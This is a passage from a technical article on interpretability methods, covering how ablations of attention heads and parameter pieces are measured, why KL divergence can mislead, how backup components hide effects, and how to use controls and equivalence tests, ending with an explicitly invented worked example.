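The logit difference, "Mango" minus "Orange", was 9.35 on the original prompt. Zeroing all 16 attention heads in layer 12 left 92.6% of it. On the altered prompt, the difference was −10.72, and the same ablation brought it to +0.08, leaving the two logits nearly equal.

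The researcher concluded that other routes can supply the answer on clean input but not on corrupted input, but the corrupted prompt is an equally valid puzzle with its own right answer. The ablation reduced the gap between the two prompts' logit differences from 20.07 to about 8.6, so the model lost more than half of its ability to tell the prompts apart. The average of the two logit differences also rose from about −0.7 to +4.4, so the ablation shifted the model towards "Mango" overall, perhaps because that fruit comes last in both lists. On the clean prompt, where "Mango" is right, this shift would have offset most of the damage.

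One pair of prompts is not enough to tell which explanation is right. But it shows that researchers should test an ablation on prompts with different correct answers, because a model can seem robust to an ablation that favours one answer whenever that answer is correct.

### Finding what single ablations miss

A large direct effect combined with a small total effect suggests self-repair. Measuring direct effects takes little compute and would have identified the name movers in the intact model. But it misses components that act through other components. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects and almost no direct ones. Measuring direct effects also misses dormant backups, which have no direct effect until another component fails.

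Researchers can also prevent the repair. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the backup heads they had identified at their normal outputs, so these heads could not compensate. The logit difference fell sharply, which confirmed that the backup heads normally do much of the repair.

Disabling components in groups is the most direct test for an OR gate, but the number of groups grows quickly with group size. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Gong and colleagues avoid searching all of them by starting from a group already known to be important. They measure the effect of ablating each remaining head, first with the known group present and then with it removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. An idle head has little effect in either case, while a backup head becomes important when the known group is removed.

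They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup and a useless component can have the same activations, the same gradients and the same single-ablation effect of zero, so no score based on these measurements of the intact model can separate them. On IOI, their ranking placed a documented backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to about 40% when they removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage, so the ranking depended on which heads they removed.

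The method measures each effect by the variance of the logit changes under the intact model's probabilities. Half this variance approximates the KL divergence when the changes are small, so this measure also gives little weight to improbable answers.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for sets of heads whose removal gave a model's output a chosen type of language impairment with a probability above 0.5. The search found 50 sets of two or more heads, and no head in them reached that probability when removed alone. Larger sets were built only when single heads failed, so the result shows that such groups exist but not how common they are.

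Restoring a component in a damaged run is the natural test for an OR gate, because either part alone can bring the behaviour back. In the fruit experiment, inserting layer 12's normal attention output into the altered run moved the logit difference 79.9% of the way to its value on the original prompt. This revealed a role that ablation on the original prompt had almost completely hidden.

Restoration has the opposite weakness, since restoring one component at a time can miss components that work together. In the same layer, heads 4 and 9 each recovered 17.2% alone but 74.8% together, like the parts of an AND gate. In the language-impairment study, models answered a median of 4 of 15 questions correctly with the heads removed, 5.5 with the best single head restored, and 8 with all of them restored. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) therefore uses both methods, disabling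 components in normal runs and restoring them in damaged ones. It reports that existing search methods could recover complete AND gates but not complete OR gates.

### Unimportant in any combination

Parameter decomposition builds the group test into the definition of importance. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, split each weight matrix into simple pieces that add up to approximately the original. A small trained network predicts each piece's causal importance, g, for each input, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies each piece by a mask

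m = g + (1 − g) × r,

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays at full strength. A piece with g = 0 may stay, disappear or keep any fraction of its strength. The importance values are correct if the output stays nearly the same for every possible combination of r values, and training pushes them as low as this condition allows. For language models, the natural measure of "nearly the same" is KL divergence.

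This prevents both halves of an OR gate from being treated as unimportant. If halves A and B both had g = 0, some masks would remove both, and the output would change. It also detects parts that cancel each other. If one part shifts the output one way and another shifts it equally far the other way, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it. A test that only removed all supposedly unimportant parts together would miss them.

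But the definition does not require both halves of an OR gate to count as important. If A has g = 1, the model always keeps A, so B can be removed without changing the output. If B is a perfect backup, B could instead have g = 1 and A could have g = 0, even though A produces the result in the intact model. A value of zero therefore means that the model can do without a component as long as it keeps the important ones. It does not prove that the component played no part in the original computation.

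No one can test every combination, so the 2025 method draws each r at random. It recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models. But in a larger model, random masks rarely remove a whole redundant group. If five pieces can each do the same job, the chance that all five masks fall below 0.1 is 1 in 100,000.

In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues extended the approach to their 67-million-parameter language model and added adversarial masks. An optimiser adjusts the r values step by step to make the KL divergence as large as possible, while the decomposition is trained to keep it small. The final decomposition had about 10,000 active pieces, and an average of 205 were important at any one position.

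With random masks, the loss on new text rose only from 2.71 to 2.84 nats per token, but the adversarial test was much harder to pass.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces therefore change the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues want better robustness, but they argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. Inactive parts of a network add small amounts of noise that normally cancel out. An unrestricted adversary could remove all the parts whose noise pushes one way and keep those that push the other way, turning harmless noise into a large error. To discourage this, their evaluation uses the same r values for every text in a batch. They suggest asking whether a decomposition withstands the combinations that people are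 likely to use when they study or edit the model.

The definition addresses much of the objection from redundancy, but removing a component that affects only the choice between two improbable answers still produces a tiny KL divergence. Testing the component in more combinations does not help if all of them affect only those two answers.

Averaging also remains a problem, although the method assigns importance separately at each position. Training minimises an average KL divergence and penalises high importance values, so keeping a piece that matters on very few tokens may raise the training loss more than removing it would. Using the same masks across a batch makes this worse, because a combination that does damage on only one rare token adds little to the adversary's objective.

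For a single behaviour, the researchers avoid both problems by replacing KL divergence with the negative log-probability of one chosen token at one position. On "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Without random or adversarial masks, the search kept only six pieces, which raised the probability to 0.895. But when an adversary could choose which of the other pieces to put back, and how strongly, the probability fell below 0.0005. Searching with adversarial masks kept 150 pieces, and the probability under attack was 0.443.

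## Thresholds, baselines and controls

A KL divergence of zero means that an ablation left the predictions unchanged, but no value above zero separates important components from unimportant ones. Researchers therefore tune their thresholds. Khadka ran ACDC on ten behaviours of GPT-2 small with thresholds of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01, and for each behaviour kept the smallest circuit whose predictions stayed close enough to the model's. None of the three thresholds produced such a circuit for naming capital cities.

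A cut-off that fits one set of measurements can also fail on another. In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026), a measure of interaction inside a network reliably ranked ablations by how well a simplified theory predicted them. A cut-off on this measure seemed to separate the theory's successes from its failures in the first 14 configurations, but it did not do so in the other 25.

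Very small KL values are also hard to compute accurately. The usual formulas add positive and negative terms that nearly cancel, so the rounding error can be larger than the result. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, checked the scores that a circuit-discovery library gives to single connections. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, 19% of the scores for IOI in GPT-2 small were negative or more than 10% off, as were 46% for the range-of-years task and 59% for IOI in GPT-2 medium.

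These errors affected scores below about 0.000001 nats, far below Khadka's thresholds, and did not change which 1,000 connections scored highest. In 16-bit arithmetic, however, only 38% of the top 1,000 in GPT-2 medium were correct. Programmers often replace negative values with zero, which hides evidence of the error and leaves the incorrect positive values unchanged. Yang and colleagues recommend computing the divergence from the logits, with a formula that adds only non-negative terms.

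### Rescaling the divergence

Khadka makes tasks easier to compare by dividing by the damage from removing everything:

f = 1 − KL / KL_cut,

where KL_cut is the divergence after overwriting every connection with its value from the altered prompt. A perfect circuit scores 1 and an empty one scores 0. A target of f = 0.9 then allows 0.05 nats on a task where KL_cut is 0.5 nats, and 0.5 nats where it is 5.

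Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, consider KL divergence unsuitable for comparing tasks because it has no upper limit. Instead, they divide the Jensen–Shannon divergence by its maximum of ln 2 and subtract the result from 1. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) gives another reason to prefer a bounded measure. A few positions where the second distribution gives a token almost no probability can dominate the KL score of a whole sentence.

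Neither method solves the problem of low answer mass. The table shows the results of applying both methods to the loss of a 95-to-5 preference, assuming that nothing else changes and that KL_cut is 2 nats.

| Answer mass | KL divergence (nats) | 1 − KL/KL_cut | 1 − normalised Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.445 | 0.777 | 0.815 |
| 0.02 | 0.0099 | 0.995 | 0.996 |

In the second row the model has lost its preference entirely, yet both scores are above 0.99. The Jensen–Shannon divergence contains the same factor m as the KL divergence, so with an answer mass of 0.02, the Jensen–Shannon score would stay at or above 0.98 even if the model moved all of that mass from one answer to the other.

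Dividing by KL_cut helps in the special case where the two prompts differ only in the answer they call for. If the altered prompt reverses the preference to 5-to-95 and affects no other token, KL_cut is 0.02 × 2.65 = 0.053 nats. The factor of 0.02 then cancels, and f falls to 0.81. But if the altered prompt also changes the other tokens enough to add 0.5 nats to KL_cut, f rises back to 0.98.

Averaging over positions can also hide a failure in a bounded score. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small model to edit strings of symbols, then found a circuit for each operation. They tested the copying circuit on prompts whose task was to swap the first and last symbols. Its score was 0.64 over the whole output, because copying and swapping both leave the symbols in between unchanged. At the positions where the two operations require different symbols, the score was 0.01.

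### When the answer is almost certain

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) found that KL divergence became unstable in a model with very confident answers. They studied whether a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, determines its answer. In one test, they blocked the answer tokens from attending to the prompt, so the prompt could influence the answer only through the written reasoning. A large KL divergence from the normal answer distribution should then mean the model was bypassing its reasoning.

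In a model trained to repair code, the answer distributions were nearly deterministic. The KL divergence depended strongly on the small amount of entropy that remained, but it did not consistently rise or fall as that entropy increased. A gradient-based measure varied much more smoothly.

Extending the earlier example with two possible answers and a logit difference of 10 shows how uneven the scale becomes.

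| Fall in logit difference | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0007 |
| 10 | 0.69 |
| 13 | 3.05 |

The last 3 units add more than 3,000 times as much divergence as the first 3. Two components with similar effects on the logits can therefore have very different KL scores, depending on how confident the model was and whether the ablation changes its top prediction.

Jia and colleagues also found that, when a hint had changed a model's answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. They therefore expected Qwen's answers to depend more on its written reasoning, but blocking access to the reasoning produced a smaller KL divergence in Qwen than in DeepSeek. This does not prove that KL divergence was misleading, because acknowledging a hint is only indirect evidence of how a model reached its answer. The researchers still use KL divergence as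 a secondary measure, especially when they have no access to a model's weights.

### An audit of attention-head ablation

Before interpreting a small effect, a researcher has to check that the code disabled the right component. Huang audited existing ablation code for GPT-2 small and found that it did not. Each layer of the model concatenates the outputs of its twelve attention heads and multiplies them by the output projection, a matrix that mixes all twelve. The code zeroed a head-sized slice after this multiplication, so it removed a little of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's.

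Huang compared this version with a correct one, which zeroes the head's output before the projection. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of four words. Across the 144 heads, the effects under the two versions had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. On DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again did not overlap. A head that appears unimportant under the faulty version could be among the most important under the correct one. Huang's code now includes an automatic test that the ablation zeroes only the requested head.

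Accuracy was at its floor on addition and near its ceiling on copying, so Huang used the log-probability of the right answer to measure each head's effect. Huang selected the five heads with the largest effects on 100 copying examples, then tested them on another 100. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on both halves, with a correlation of 0.974.

On the new examples, ablating one of the five selected heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average. Huang compared this with 1,000 random sets of five heads, which averaged 0.029 nats, and 1,000 sets from the same layers, which averaged 0.051. No control set had as large an effect, so the selected heads' effect on copying is well supported.

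The evidence that these heads are specific to copying is much weaker. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on addition by 0.139 nats, but 7.8% of random sets showed at least as large a difference. When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 examples per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats, and 27.4% of random sets matched or exceeded it. In DistilGPT2, however, the difference was clear, at 0.492 nats. Huang used only one split of the data and only zero ablation, so some of the damage may come from the unnatural zeros.

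Controls need enough draws to be useful. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) compares selected heads in a vision-language model with 20 random sets from the same layers, and with 20 more that also have a similar amount of attention on the image. One selected set beat all the attention-matched controls but not all the layer-matched ones. With 20 draws, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.05, even for a set that beats every control. The paper uses 250 draws for two settings, which lowers the minimum to 0.004.

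Controls can also supply a threshold. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues added random paths to published circuits in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), assumed that the new connections did nothing useful, and measured the effect of removing them one at a time. They called an original connection unnecessary if its effect clearly failed to exceed 90% of these reference effects. Removing the lowest-ranked connections, up to about half of the range-of-years circuit and 20% of the IOI circuit, had little effect on how well the circuits matched the model.

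Comparing a head's KL divergence with those of other heads in its layer is better than choosing a threshold in nats by habit, but it shows only the head's relative effect. If every head in the layer contributes to the task, a head with an average effect still matters.

### Showing that an effect is negligible

A test that finds no significant effect may have used too few prompts. If an ablation changes no answers on 20 prompts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. With 200 prompts and no failures, the upper limit is 1.5%. Ruling out a failure rate of 5% takes at least 59 prompts with no failures.

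*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains how to support a claim that an effect is negligible. The researcher first decides the smallest effect that would matter, then tests whether the data rule out effects that large in either direction. The usual version at the 5% level requires the whole 90% confidence interval to lie inside the chosen limits (*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, 2026). For an ablation, the limits should be set on task performance, such as a change of at most 5 percentage points in accuracy.

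A significance test against zero makes little sense for KL divergence, because any change in the output makes it positive. It is more useful to estimate an upper limit on the average KL divergence across other prompts of the same kind. Even a tight limit supports a claim about the task only after the researcher converts it into a task loss, for example with the KL/m rule.

Shi and colleagues use the word "equivalence" for a different test, which assumes that a circuit performs as well as the model. The circuit passes unless the test finds evidence against this, so a small sample makes passing easier. They count the two as equivalent if the model outperforms the circuit on 40% to 60% of all possible prompts. If a researcher tried only ten prompts and the model did better on eight, the circuit would still pass, because a model with a true rate of 60% would do better on eight or more about 17%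 of the time. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the test misses a real difference.

The number of independent observations also matters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) sets limits of ±0.4 standard deviations in advance and reports an interval within them, from −0.334 to 0.139. But its 195 measurements came from only 75 prompts. The smallest effect the study could reliably detect was 0.335 standard deviations if all 195 measurements were independent, but about 0.54 if only the 75 prompts were independent. The paper therefore limits its conclusion to the individual measurements. The same problem can affect IOI prompts, because hundreds of sentences may share 15 templates.

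Another option is to report the narrowest limits that the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does with more than 11,000 paired trials. Readers then have to decide for themselves what size of loss is acceptable.

A mean KL divergence can pass an equivalence test even when the divergence is very large on a few prompts. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) measures the KL divergence for each of three circuits on a million pairs of normal and altered inputs. The worst cases were far above the mean for every circuit, though less so for the range-of-years circuit. The paper therefore also reports high percentiles and the maximum.

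### A worked test of one head

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher wants to know whether one attention head matters when a model chooses between two names. They measure choice accuracy, the share of prompts on which the right name outranks the wrong one, and decide in advance that a loss of up to 5 percentage points is negligible. They run an ablation suited to this question on 200 independent prompts that they did not use to select the head. For simplicity, the prompts fall into three groups, and all prompts in a group give the same result.

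| Prompts | Answer mass | KL divergence (nats) | Logit difference, before and after | Right choices, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 178 | 0.60 | 0.001 | 3.00, 2.90 | 178, 178 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.014 | 2.94, −0.41 | 20, 0 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.628 | 2.94, −0.41 | 2, 0 |

The mean KL divergence is 0.0086 nats, so the head would count as unimportant under a threshold of 0.01. But choice accuracy drops from 100% to 89%. The 90% confidence interval for this drop is about 8 to 15 points, entirely above the 5-point limit, so the head matters for this task.

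The researcher then ablates each of the other 11 heads in the layer in the same way. Their mean KL divergences range from 0.002 to 0.012 nats, so the tested head looks typical on that measure. Ablating them lowers choice accuracy by 0 to 1.5 points, so the tested head's larger loss stands out. The tested head would rank first among the 12 by chance one time in 12, so the size of the gap is stronger evidence than the rank.

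Leaving out any one of these items would weaken or change the verdict.

| Left out | What the researcher might conclude | What the missing item adds |
|---|---|---|
| Answer mass | The head decides the model's next word on 22 prompts | On 20 of them, the model almost always writes something other than the two names |
| KL divergence | The ablation may have damaged the whole output | On 178 prompts, no token's probability changed by more than about 2 points |
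| Logit difference | The other 178 prompts may have come close to failing | Their logit difference fell by only 0.1 |
| Choice accuracy | The effect is minor, because 85% of the mean logit difference remains | The average hides 22 reversed choices |
| Upper tail | The KL divergence is small everywhere | Two prompts account for 73% of the total |
| Matched heads | Any head in the layer might do similar damage | None of the others costs more than 1.5 points |
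| Limit set in advance | An 11-point loss is acceptable | The researcher had decided that 5 points was the most they would accept |

Using fewer prompts could also change the conclusion. With 20 prompts and two reversed choices, an ordinary paired test would give a p-value of 0.5, which a careless researcher might report as no effect. But the 90% interval would run from about 2 to 28 percentage points, so the result would be inconclusive.

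The definition of accuracy matters just as much. Suppose the researcher had counted an answer as correct only if the right name was the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. The 20 low-mass prompts would count as failures both before and after the ablation, and accuracy would fall only from 90% to 89%. The interval for the loss would end at about 3 points, which is inside the limit. The head would therefore pass a properly conducted equivalence test, even though accuracy defined this way could not reflect most of the damage.

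If choice accuracy itself had fallen by only 1 point, the same interval would support the claim that this ablation caused negligible loss on this task. The researcher would still need to ablate the head together with possible backups before concluding that it plays no part in the intact model.
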